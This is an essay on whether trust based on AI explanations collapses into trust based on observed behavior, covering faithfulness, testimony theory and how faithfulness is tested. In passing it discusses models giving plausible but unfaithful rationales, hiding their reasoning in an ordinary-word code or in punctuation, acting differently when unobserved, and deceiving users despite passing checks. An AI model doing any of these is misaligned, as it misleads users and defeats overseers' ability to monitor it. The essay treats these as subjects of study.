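# Whether trust from AI explanations collapses into trust from observed behavior

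## Two grounds for trusting an AI system

Trust in artificial intelligence is, roughly, a person's willingness to rely on an AI system when it might be wrong and a mistake would leave that person worse off. This trust can rest on an understanding of how the system reaches its answers, or on evidence that its answers have usually been right. Explainable AI, the field that builds tools to describe what AI systems are doing, has grown partly because people hope that understanding will produce trust. But most of these descriptions are themselves machine output, and they can be wrong about what caused an answer. So it is an open question whether trust based on explanations has a ground of its own. The collapse thesis is the view that it does not, and that such trust is a form of trust in observed behavior.

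A loan officer deciding on an application might see a credit model's score, the model's accuracy record and a few sentences of reasons. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built almost exactly this system from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Their model scored 0.954 on ROC-AUC, a standard measure of ranking. This means that, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier about 95 times in 100. They used two common tools to estimate how far each input pushed the score up or down, then gave the largest estimates to a small language model, which wrote a short rationale.

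One applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model put the risk of default at 94%, and the rationale attributed this to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to start a venture. According to the estimates, however, this applicant's age, income and venture plan all lowered the risk. The largest factor by a wide margin was the size of the loan, which the rationale never mentions. The rationale still reads well, and a busy officer would probably accept it. This is one audited case with one small model (2.7 billion parameters), and Pratama and Tseng say explicitly that it gives no failure rate.

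The accuracy record shows how well the model ranks borrowers in general. The reasons seem to show that the model reached this particular score in a way a sensible lender would accept. Do they add a second ground for trust, or are they only more output for the officer to judge?

### What the trust is in

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a person as trusting a model when they perceive it as trustworthy to some contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. A contract is any stated or implied commitment about what the model will do, such as give correct scores or treat applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it. Trust also requires risk, so an officer who cannot imagine the score being wrong, or who would lose nothing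 if it were, does not trust the model in this sense.

Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the model's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change the person's trust. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A well-funded team may build both a good model and a good interface, so the two tend to go together. But a user who trusts the model because of the interface would still trust it if someone quietly made the model worse. That trust is unwarranted, even while the model is good. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not settle how much trust is right.

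Naming the contract helps show what an explanation might add. Suppose a model is right only half the time, and an explanation reveals that it relies on a pattern that works for some groups of applicants and fails for others. The model's overall accuracy has not changed, but the officer now knows when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues consider this a gain in trust that the model is correct on particular cases. Ferrario and Loi object that the explanation improves the officer's use of the model but leaves the model as reliable as before, so the extra trust properly belongs to the pair of model and user. They also hold that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring, and an officer who uses explanations to catch errors is monitoring the model.

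That second objection depends on a particular theory of trust, so a reader who rejects the theory can set it aside. A simpler worry about the example is that the officer could learn the same thing without an explanation, by breaking down the model's past results by group. An explanation might be a quicker way to find the pattern, but in this case it adds nothing to what a more detailed record would show.

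### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust in two. *Intrinsic trust* comes from the model's reasoning, and it requires two things:

1. "the user successfully comprehends the true reasoning process of the model"; and
2. that process "matches the user's priors of agreeable reasoning", that is, the user's prior views on how such a decision should be made.

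A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know how an expert should approach the task gains no intrinsic trust from following it. The prior beliefs needed for intrinsic trust can be modest, though. A user may believe only that the number of commas in a text shouldn't affect the decision, and seeing that the model ignores commas then gives them some reason to trust it to be correct.

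*Extrinsic trust* comes from the model's behavior. It also has two requirements:

1. the model is trustworthy; and
2. the evaluation scheme is trustworthy.

Jacovi and colleagues say that extrinsic trust is in essence "trust in the evaluation scheme". A trustworthy scheme tests the model on cases that match the ones the user will rely on it for later. More strictly, only a model capable of keeping the contract can pass the evaluation. The figure of 0.954 is useful to the loan officer only if next month's applicants resemble those in the dataset. The evidence can come from test sets with known answers, from the model's record after deployment, or from an expert's opinion. The trust a non-expert gains from that opinion is extrinsic, whether the expert studied the model's behavior or its reasoning. If the bank's auditor goes through the model line by line and approves it, the loan officer who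 hears of the approval gains extrinsic trust.

On a causal account, good reasoning makes a model trustworthy, and a trustworthy model produces good results, such as correct answers on a fair test. Intrinsic trust is based on the cause of trustworthiness, and extrinsic trust on its effects. Either can be a sound guide to whether the model is trustworthy, much as a mechanic might judge an engine by taking it apart or by driving the car. If this account is right, the two grounds are separate, because a person could have access to the model's reasoning without a record of its results, or the reverse.

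These requirements must actually hold, and a user may be unable to tell whether they do. An officer who reads the rationale in Pratama and Tseng's example may feel sure of understanding the score and agreeing with the logic, but has no intrinsic trust by this definition, because the rationale misdescribes the process. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) uses the term more loosely, describing intrinsic trust as a "sense" that clinicians gain when a system's outputs are interpretable and fit clinical reasoning. A false but agreeable explanation can produce that sense just as a true one can. On Kelly's usage, the misled officer has intrinsic trust. The stricter definition is the one worth testing, because it is much harder to see why trust in Kelly's sense should be a ground for relying on a system.

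Jacovi and colleagues illustrate intrinsic trust with a doctor who seems more trustworthy because she cites respected studies to support her claims. They illustrate extrinsic trust with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from an institution known for examining its students rigorously.

The doctor who cites studies is a strained example of intrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues say the patient need not understand the studies, "merely that they are respectable" and that they agree with the doctor's claims. But a study is respectable because of where it appeared and what other experts think of it, so the patient is relying on its reputation. Jacovi and colleagues class expert opinion and authority as extrinsic.

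They could reply that the patient may hold, as a prior, that a good doctor bases her advice on respected research, and may see that this doctor does. The patient's trust in the *doctor* would then be intrinsic, at a coarse level of detail, even though the patient's trust in the *studies* is extrinsic. I find this only partly convincing because it moves the difficulty to the doctor's reasoning. The patient sees her cite the studies but doesn't see her use them to reach the diagnosis.

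 She might have made up her mind on a hunch and looked for the references afterwards.

### Four things people call an explanation

The reasons on the loan officer's screen could come from several sources, some much closer than others to the computation that produced the score.

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A person can follow the whole calculation, from application to score, in a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points for a handful of inputs. But Ferrario and Loi note that a tree with a thousand nodes, or a linear formula with hundreds of variables, is arguably no easier to understand than other models. Simple models can also be less accurate. The simplest model that Pratama and Tseng tested, a logistic regression, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.866. At the cutoffs they chose, it wrongly flagged 570 of 5,095 good borrowers, compared with 40 for their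 main model.

A readable model differs from other explanations because the user sees the operation itself. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that users of other explanations still have to trust the developer that the explanation represents the system accurately. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives more weight to some words than to others. Researchers had treated these weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

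A **post-hoc explanation** is an account that the model or a separate tool produces after the answer. SHAP and LIME, the two tools in the credit system, produce explanations of this kind. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing out a group's winnings. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. On the same credit model, the two tools shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them in a different order, and the factor that LIME ranked highest came eleventh under SHAP.

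A language model can also write a post-hoc explanation of its own answer. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to estimate the chance that a borrower would repay, using a template that put the explanation after the estimate. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation could not affect the estimate.

A **chain of thought** is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Everything already written feeds into what the model writes next, so a chain of thought can influence the answer in a way that a post-hoc explanation cannot, though it may not have done so in a given case. Users often do not see the original text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati,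 2026). Such a summary is a post-hoc explanation of the chain of thought and can introduce its own errors.

**A finding about the model's internals.** Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside a model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes this work as identifying individual features, which are pieces of information the model represents, and connecting them into a causal circuit that performs a task. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies this research as post-hoc because its tools approximate the model's computation and lose some of it. That is fair, but researchers can also alter an internal component and see whether the answer changes. The survey acknowledges that such interventions give a more faithful account of the particular component, but says that many small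 results like these are hard to combine into an explanation of the model's overall behavior.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two because an explanation can easily have one property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would be acting on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Testing whether an explanation is faithful is harder than defining faithfulness.

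Plausible explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 57.3% of them correct, compared with 64.5% for those who also saw the chain of thought and 66.0% for those who saw a post-hoc argument for each answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that these explanations are "persuasive but not informative".

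Their numbers look somewhat more favorable than that. With the chain of thought, acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9% to 76.0%, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed near 54%. But each group had only 25 people, so neither interpretation is certain. Even a real improvement would not show that the chains of thought were faithful, because a text can help someone judge whether an answer is right without describing how the model got there.

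An explanation therefore needs grounds for trust just as a score does. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* that automated explanations also come from algorithms, so trust in them is desirable only if it is warranted. They want developers to state what each explanation tool can and cannot do, so that others can evaluate whether it works as described. If evaluating a tool means looking at how well it has performed, then the loan officer who turned to the reasons for a second ground for trust is again relying on a track record, this time the explanation tool's.

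## The argument that an explanation is one more piece of behavior

According to the collapse thesis, every user of an explanation is in the loan officer's position and has only observed behavior to fall back on. The argument has three premises:

1. What a user receives as an explanation is an output of some system.
2. An output supports trust in the process behind it only if there is reason to think the output is faithful.
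3. The only such reason is how well outputs of that kind have matched behavior.

So trust from explanations is trust from observed behavior. "Matched behavior" here means something a person can check from outside. If a rationale gives the size of the loan as the main reason for a high risk score, someone can lower the loan amount and see whether the score falls. A tool whose rationales usually pass such checks has a good record.

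Premise 1 fits post-hoc explanations best. An officer who reads a rationale from Pratama and Tseng's system sees nothing of the credit model itself. The premise fits a short decision tree worst, because an officer who follows the tree is doing the computation, not reading a report of it. The officer must still believe that the bank really runs that tree, but that is a belief about the bank, not the model. A chain of thought falls in between, because it can be part of the computation as well as a description of it.

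Premise 2 holds whenever someone uses an explanation as evidence about how a system works. It matters less when they use the explanation as advice. Suppose the rationale for an applicant's score is that the applicant wants to borrow a full year's income. The officer can confirm this from the application and judge it a good reason for caution, whether or not it influenced the model. The officer then has some reason to accept the score but none to trust the process that produced it. A mathematical proof is an extreme case, since a reader who can check it need not care how anyone found it.

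Premise 3 is the most ambitious, because of the word "only". It is most convincing for explanations that a language model writes after its answer, since the way the model produces the text doesn't guarantee any connection with the earlier computation. It is less obvious for SHAP, where a user might appeal to the mathematics behind the tool instead of its track record. A defender of the premise would reply that the mathematics guarantees a certain way of dividing up the score, but that someone still has to check whether this division describes what the model does.

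Some philosophers take a similar view of instruments. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, summarizes Ernest Sosa's account, on which a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so. The user might have seen it give good results many times, or heard from others that it works, and neither involves knowing how the instrument works.

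### What would collapse into what

The conclusion that "trust from explanations is trust from observed behavior" is easy to misread because it could be a claim about definitions, evidence or usefulness.

As a claim about definitions, it is false under those of Jacovi and colleagues. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning process, and a person can study a thousand test results without understanding it. The definitions even seem to allow a mixed case. Suppose the officer understands an accurate rationale and agrees with its reasoning, but believes the rationale only because the tool has a good record. The trust appears to be intrinsic because the officer understands the true process, even though the evidence for it is a track record. Neither of the two requirements for intrinsic trust concerns how the user came to believe the explanation.

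The three premises predict the mixed case. They support the version of the collapse thesis worth debating, which is that trust from explanations, when warranted, rests on the same kind of evidence as trust from behavior.

Even if an explanation is only as good as its record, it can add information that a record of answers lacks. People believe a thermometer because of its past readings, but those readings do not include today's temperature.

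Invented numbers make the difference clearer. A run of the credit model is *sound* if it reached its score in a way a sensible lender would accept. Suppose 100 of the last 200 runs were sound. An officer with no other information should then be 50% confident that the next run will be sound. The bank is considering two explanation tools. Both produce a reassuring rationale for 90% of sound runs, but they differ on unsound ones.

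| Invented figures | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound runs with a reassuring rationale | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unsound runs with a reassuring rationale | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Chance that a run with a reassuring rationale is sound | 90 of 170, or 53% | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Chance that a run without one is sound | 10 of 30, or 33% | 10 of 100, or 10% |

Using the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the officer multiplies the odds they held before reading the rationale by the ratio of the two rates. With tool A, even odds become 90 to 80, barely an improvement. With tool B, they become 90 to 10.

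The officer relies on tool B entirely because of its track record, since someone had to examine past runs to learn the two rates. The claim about evidence is therefore true in this example. But the rationales add a great deal of information about individual cases. With them, the officer can treat two applicants with the same score very differently, being 90% confident in one run and 10% confident in the other. Without them, the officer would be 50% confident in both.

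A defender of the collapse thesis could answer that rationales are behavior too, so the record of observed behavior should include them. That is fair, but then the claim that explanations add nothing to the record is trivial, because the record already contains them.

Filling in the example's row for unsound runs is difficult because someone must know which runs were unsound. Correct scores do not settle this, because a model can reach a correct score for bad reasons. A tester who sees only scores and rationales can measure how well they agree, but that is not quite the same as knowing which runs were unsound. The rates can also change. If a developer trains a model to write rationales that officers like, reassuring text will probably become more common in unsound runs, and tool B will become like tool A.

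There is also evidence that explanations help predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and collected an explanation with each answer. Five predictor models then predicted what the same model would answer about a slightly different patient, once from the original answer alone and once with the explanation as well. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, although a minority of explanations misled all five predictors. The predictors saw only one earlier answer, so the result shows that an explanation adds information to the answer it accompanies. A predictor with thousands of past answers might gain less from the explanation.

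### Explanations on the same plane as answers

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a more detailed argument that a language model's explanation is just another output. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Sarkar argues that to describe how it really reached the answer, the model would have to use facts about that process, such as which training data, parameters or internal activations were involved. If it has no access to these facts, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not ground the explanation in these facts.

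Sarkar proposes calling these texts *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. They are on "the same plane of reasoning" as the answer and reveal no more of the process beneath it than the answer does. One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it "is a real case" and that legal databases contained it, and the lawyer treated this second output as a check on the first.

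Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with *mechanismal* explanations, which represent facts about the underlying mechanism, and counts SHAP and LIME as mechanismal. But LIME is connected to the credit model only through the scores that the model gives to altered applications. A LIME explanation therefore summarizes observed behavior, so trust in it fits the collapse thesis well despite Sarkar's distinction.

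The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the claim about access. Sarkar states it as a condition and cites studies in which models failed to explain their own outputs accurately. But most current language models compute each new token using internal values they computed for earlier tokens, so traces of the process behind an answer can be available while the model writes its explanation. Whether the model uses them to describe that process accurately is an empirical question.

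Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A more modest interpretation is that a model that tends to give weight to age when judging heart disease also tends to mention age when asked for its reasons, without introspecting. On either interpretation, an explanation can be a piece of behavior, just as an answer is, and still carry information about what produced the answer.

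Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful for prompting people to think critically about an output, provided nobody mistakes them for reports on the mechanism. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take up this idea in *From Plausible to Actionable* and recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

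They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this advice. A doctor who can assess the clinical evidence independently does not need to know whether it influenced the model. Faithfulness matters when the doctor wants to know whether to rely on the model for the next patient, or when the evidence is too specialized for the doctor to assess.

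### Accepting the collapse

Some people would accept most of this and see little to worry about. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioral scientist Nick Chater and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, point out that people trust each other even though they cannot inspect one another's neurons. Human explanations don't clearly show what happens in a person's mind either, because people often confabulate, meaning they sincerely give reasons they constructed after the fact.

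On this account, everyday trust survives because people test one another's reasons. They ask what would follow if an assumption were different, object when an answer contradicts an earlier one, and notice over time whether the reasons are consistent. Chater and Myers want people to test AI systems in the same way, throughout their use as well as before release. They suggest that practical trust may depend most on whether a system behaves coherently across contexts, responds to challenges and corrects itself. People would judge all of these by observing behavior, so a defender of the collapse thesis could agree with the whole proposal.

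There may sometimes be no alternative to trusting without an explanation. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for a concept that both parties already share and that the explainer can connect to the new idea. In the simplest version of their model, an explainer with 1,000 concepts, nine of which the listener shares, needs 100 attempts on average to find one. Even honest and motivated parties may sensibly give up before that, and the listener must then trust the explainer or do without the information.

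Whether coherence is enough depends on the contract, meaning what the user trusts the system to do. A contract to give accurate risk scores suits this approach fairly well, because mistakes eventually show up as defaults. A contract not to discriminate by race is harder to check, because a model could give coherent reasons in every conversation while relying on a postcode that stands in for race. Cross-examination might never reveal this, although tests with altered applications could. A contract to behave the same way when nobody is checking is harder still, because somebody is checking during every test. Chater and Myers themselves warn that a system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, or be trying to deceive its users.

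The comparison with people also proves less than it seems to. Evidence that people confabulate is a reason to trust human explanations less, not to trust machine explanations more. People can also draw on a shared evolutionary history and similar bodies and minds when they interpret each other, as Chater and Myers acknowledge. A coherent record from another person adds to that evidence, whereas trust in an AI system has to depend much more on the record itself.

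### The older dispute about testimony

Philosophers have long debated the similar problem of what justifies a listener in believing what someone tells them. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that we gain knowledge from testimony but disagree about how and when.

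*Reductionists* hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this view to Hume, although O'Brien (2020) argues in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* that Hume was not a reductionist. *Global* reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that this is hopeless, because checking what Alice told us usually means asking Bill, and then we need a reason to believe Bill. *Local* reductionists require only reasons to believe this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion.

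Premise 3 of the argument for collapse is close to local reductionism about explanations. The comparison confirms that shared evidence does not make explanations redundant, since reductionists have never denied that listeners learn from speakers. Someone who believes a friend's news only because the friend has a good track record still learns the news.

The comparison also shows how demanding premise 3 is. In the encyclopedia's example, a friend says he has a new puppy, and the listener can go to the friend's home and look. After enough visits, the listener has a record of how often the friend's reports were true. An officer who doubts a rationale can't check it this way, because the rationale is about a computation. Unless someone has tools for looking inside the model, the officer can compare the rationale only with more scores and rationales.

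*Anti-reductionists*, following Thomas Reid, hold that listeners have a default right to believe what people tell them. Listeners lose this right when they have a *defeater*, which is evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. A visitor to a foreign city seems justified in following a stranger's directions, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. If a right like this covered AI explanations, premise 3 would be false, because users could believe an explanation without any record of past matches.

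### Whether a default right could cover AI explanations

Reid based the default right on human nature. He held that people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and that they have some sense of when not to believe. A language model may not be disposed to tell the truth, and the human sense of when to be suspicious may not work on machine text. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey invented a case closer to an AI user's situation. Aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, that says tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would still seem irrational. Critics use this case against the default right in general. A defender can keep the right for human strangers by answering that aliens are a different kind of source, but that answer would also exclude language models.

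Tyler Burge's version of the default right rests on an argument that can be applied to machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, the argument is that speech and writing indicate propositional thought, propositional thought indicates a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, would reject the first step for language models on the ground that they imitate thought without understanding the words they produce.

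That view is contested. But even if a system is a rational source on lending, it does not follow that it is a good source on its own computations. The evidence of confabulation suggests that even people, Burge's paradigm of rational sources, are often wrong about why they decided as they did. So the default right to believe a source is weakest when the source explains its own decisions.

Another objection concerns responsibility. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who held that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. They argue that machines cannot "stand behind" their words because they cannot bear responsibility, so their outputs are not testimony and justify a belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) likewise holds that a language model inherits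 "artifacts of testimonial practice" from its training text, but not the standing of a speaker. On this view, the loan officer should ask who at the bank vouches for the rationales. That person would need grounds for vouching, most likely a track record. In that case, the officer's trust would rest indirectly on the same evidence as before.

Iizuka reports that the philosopher Adam Carter is optimistic about an anti-reductionist account of knowledge from ChatGPT, because users can filter what it tells them. Iizuka tests this idea with a simple model in which a system's statements are true with probability *a* and a user correctly sorts true statements from false ones with probability *b*. The chance that a statement the user accepts is true is then *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the system's statements are true 60% of the time, a user who sorts correctly 90% of the time raises that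 chance to about 93%.

Iizuka does not consider this conclusive, because nobody knows how well people's filters work on AI. Explanations are especially hard to filter. A user may know enough about lending to spot a false statement about a loan, but has no independent knowledge of the model's computation to check an explanation against. If the user can only guess, *b* is 50% and the formula gives 60%, the same as the source's reliability. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

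Even if a default right did cover AI explanations, it would probably not help users much at present. Researchers have repeatedly found models giving reasons that did not drive their answers, and anyone who knows this has a defeater. Such a user needs positive reasons to believe a given explanation, as reductionists say users always do. This could change for a future kind of system, but people would presumably learn of the change from that system's record.

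Pritchard argues that a good record is not enough either, because trustworthiness requires that failure could not easily happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump would be statistically reliable, but no sensible person would trust it. Generative AI also falls short on Pritchard's account, because it can produce false statements in unexpected ways even when it is usually right. The same worry applies to an explanation tool that has matched behavior so far but would have given a different explanation after a trivial change in the prompt. More tests with varied prompts would expose some of this fragility. But the parachute's near failures are easiest to see by examining how it opens, which is a reason to doubt that trust can rest on records of success alone.

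### Ways out of the argument

The argument for collapse can fail in several places, and each raises a question to carry forward:

- Can a test of faithfulness reach the process itself, or does every such test only compare some outputs with others?
- When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, does that text shape the answer reliably enough to count as part of the process?
- Can some explanations be worth believing because users can check them, whatever the record of the system that produced them?
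- Can researchers who look inside a model establish that an explanation is faithful without falling back on a record of past matches?
- Does trust in observed behavior itself require some understanding of the process, so that neither kind of trust can do without the other?

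## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and how this is tested

Whether a test can reveal a model's process depends partly on what faithfulness means. A faithful explanation accurately represents the process behind the answer, so faithfulness is about that process. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreement on what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes, so they identified the assumptions behind researchers' existing tests.

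The boldest assumption they found, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models "will make the same predictions if and only if" both "use the same reasoning process". They report that researchers rely on it, but leave open whether it is true. Two models that reason in the same way will make the same predictions, apart from any randomness. But the assumption also says that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If that were true, enough outputs would determine the reasoning process, and faithfulness would in effect be a fact about outputs.

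### A rule and a lookup table

Suppose a bank's application form accepts incomes and loan amounts in whole thousands of dollars, from $1,000 to $200,000, so there are 40,000 possible applications. One program flags an application as risky if the loan is more than half of the applicant's income. Another program looks up each application in a table of 40,000 entries, which clerks filled in one at a time using their own judgment. By coincidence, every entry matches the first program's result.

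Both programs print the same explanation with each result: "I compared the loan with half of the income." This is true of the rule program but false of the table program. Because the programs also give the same result for every possible application, no test of their outputs can distinguish them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation of a certain length, and argued that it could behave just like an intelligent speaker without being intelligent.

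The example also shows how the Model Assumption can mislead a tester. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to derive that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. By that standard, a method would fail if it correctly described one program as applying a rule and the other as using a table, but could pass if it described both as applying the rule.

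No real language model is just a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to store. A model that answers new prompts well must use a more compact process. But different compact processes can also give the same answers. One person might work out 25 × 16 by long multiplication and another by noticing that it equals 100 × 4.

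Outputs can still settle some of an explanation's claims. "A smaller loan could have avoided the flag" is a claim about what the result *depends on*. It is true of both programs, and anyone can confirm it by lowering the loan. Outputs alone cannot confirm "I compared the loan with half of the income," because that is a claim about *how* the program reached the result. Most explanations make both kinds of claim.

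### How the tests work

Researchers usually test a language model's explanations by changing something and watching what the model does. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews the main test designs and illustrates several with the problem 3! (1 × 2 × 3).

In one test, researchers insert a word into the model's input. If the model's answer changes but its new explanation never mentions the word, the explanation fails. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave the model Llama 2 70B a sentence about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and asked whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. The model gave a 75% probability to "neutral", meaning that they might or might not be. When the researchers changed "horses" to "joyous horses", the model gave a 94% probability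 to "contradiction" and explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This explanation passes because it mentions "joyous".

This test assumes that the inserted word caused the change, but an edit can also shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. Some edits are also odd. In another of Siegel and colleagues' examples, "a person" became "a takeout person", which makes it hard to tell what the right answer would be. An explanation that repeats the whole input passes every time. The test also counts only changes in the top answer, so it ignores a word that raises an answer's probability from 1% to 49% but counts one that raises it from 49% to 51%.

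Siegel and colleagues therefore measure how much each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, and whether explanations mention the influential words more often than the others. Their score is a correlation, so 0 means no relationship. On commonsense questions with five options, Llama 2 70B failed the original test 24% of the time, its best result on the three datasets. But its correlation there was 0.08, compared with 0.41 on sentence pairs like the one about the horses. The explanations for the commonsense questions mentioned influential words because they repeated so much of the question.

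A tester can also add a hint to the question. In Parcalabescu and Frank's illustration, a model correctly answers that 3! is 6. The user then asks again, suggesting that the answer is 3. This time the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers 3. The tester knows that the suggestion influenced the answer, but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize the hint, in which case nobody should expect it to report the hint's influence. That is a good reason not to call the model dishonest, but its explanation would still omit a cause of the answer. A more serious limitation is that the test checks only the planted influence, so it can miss false claims about anything else. The test also works only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. Mayne and colleagues call this a "vanishing signal problem".

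Other tests corrupt the chain of thought. Suppose a model writes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" and then answers 6. The tester changes the 6 in the reasoning to 8 and lets the model continue. If the model still answers 6, its answer did not depend on the written reasoning, and the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Testers also cut the reasoning short or replace it with dots, which should change the answer if the reasoning is faithful. Rewording the reasoning should leave the answer the same.

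These tests assume that the model can't reach the answer without the written reasoning. A model that can solve 3! without it may answer from the question alone, or may correct the mistake in the reasoning. Even if the answer depends on the text, the text may not affect it in the way a reader would expect. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between *causal* faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the text, and *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model reached the answer. A model that used ordinary words as a private code could meet the first requirement but not the second.

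Something like this may happen in simpler systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier receives nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for example by selecting commas for one class and periods for another. Jacovi and Goldberg correctly predicted 69% of one system's verdicts on film reviews from the positions of the selected words alone, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing had ruled out such a code, though, as they say, it doesn't prove that the system used one.

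The last design tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then described a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, and five other models tried to predict GPT-5.2's answer for this employee. All five were right when shown GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong when shown Claude's.

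This test counts an observer's wrong predictions against the explanation, even when they come from missing background knowledge. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. An observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could be little help here, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. To limit this problem, Mayne and colleagues use related questions that differ from the original in at most two features.

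### Are these tests only measuring self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness itself. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests feed a model special inputs and check whether its outputs fit together, without examining what happens inside it. A model could produce its answers in one way and its explanations in another, and the two could still agree.

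The lookup table supports the claim that self-consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness, since the program is perfectly consistent and its explanation is false. Whether self-consistency is necessary is less clear. Suppose an erratic model relies on loan size for one applicant and ignores it for a very similar one. "I relied on the size of the loan" could be a faithful explanation of the first decision even though the second seems to contradict it. A failed test shows that the explanation is a poor guide to similar cases, which usually makes it suspect but does not prove it false of the original case.

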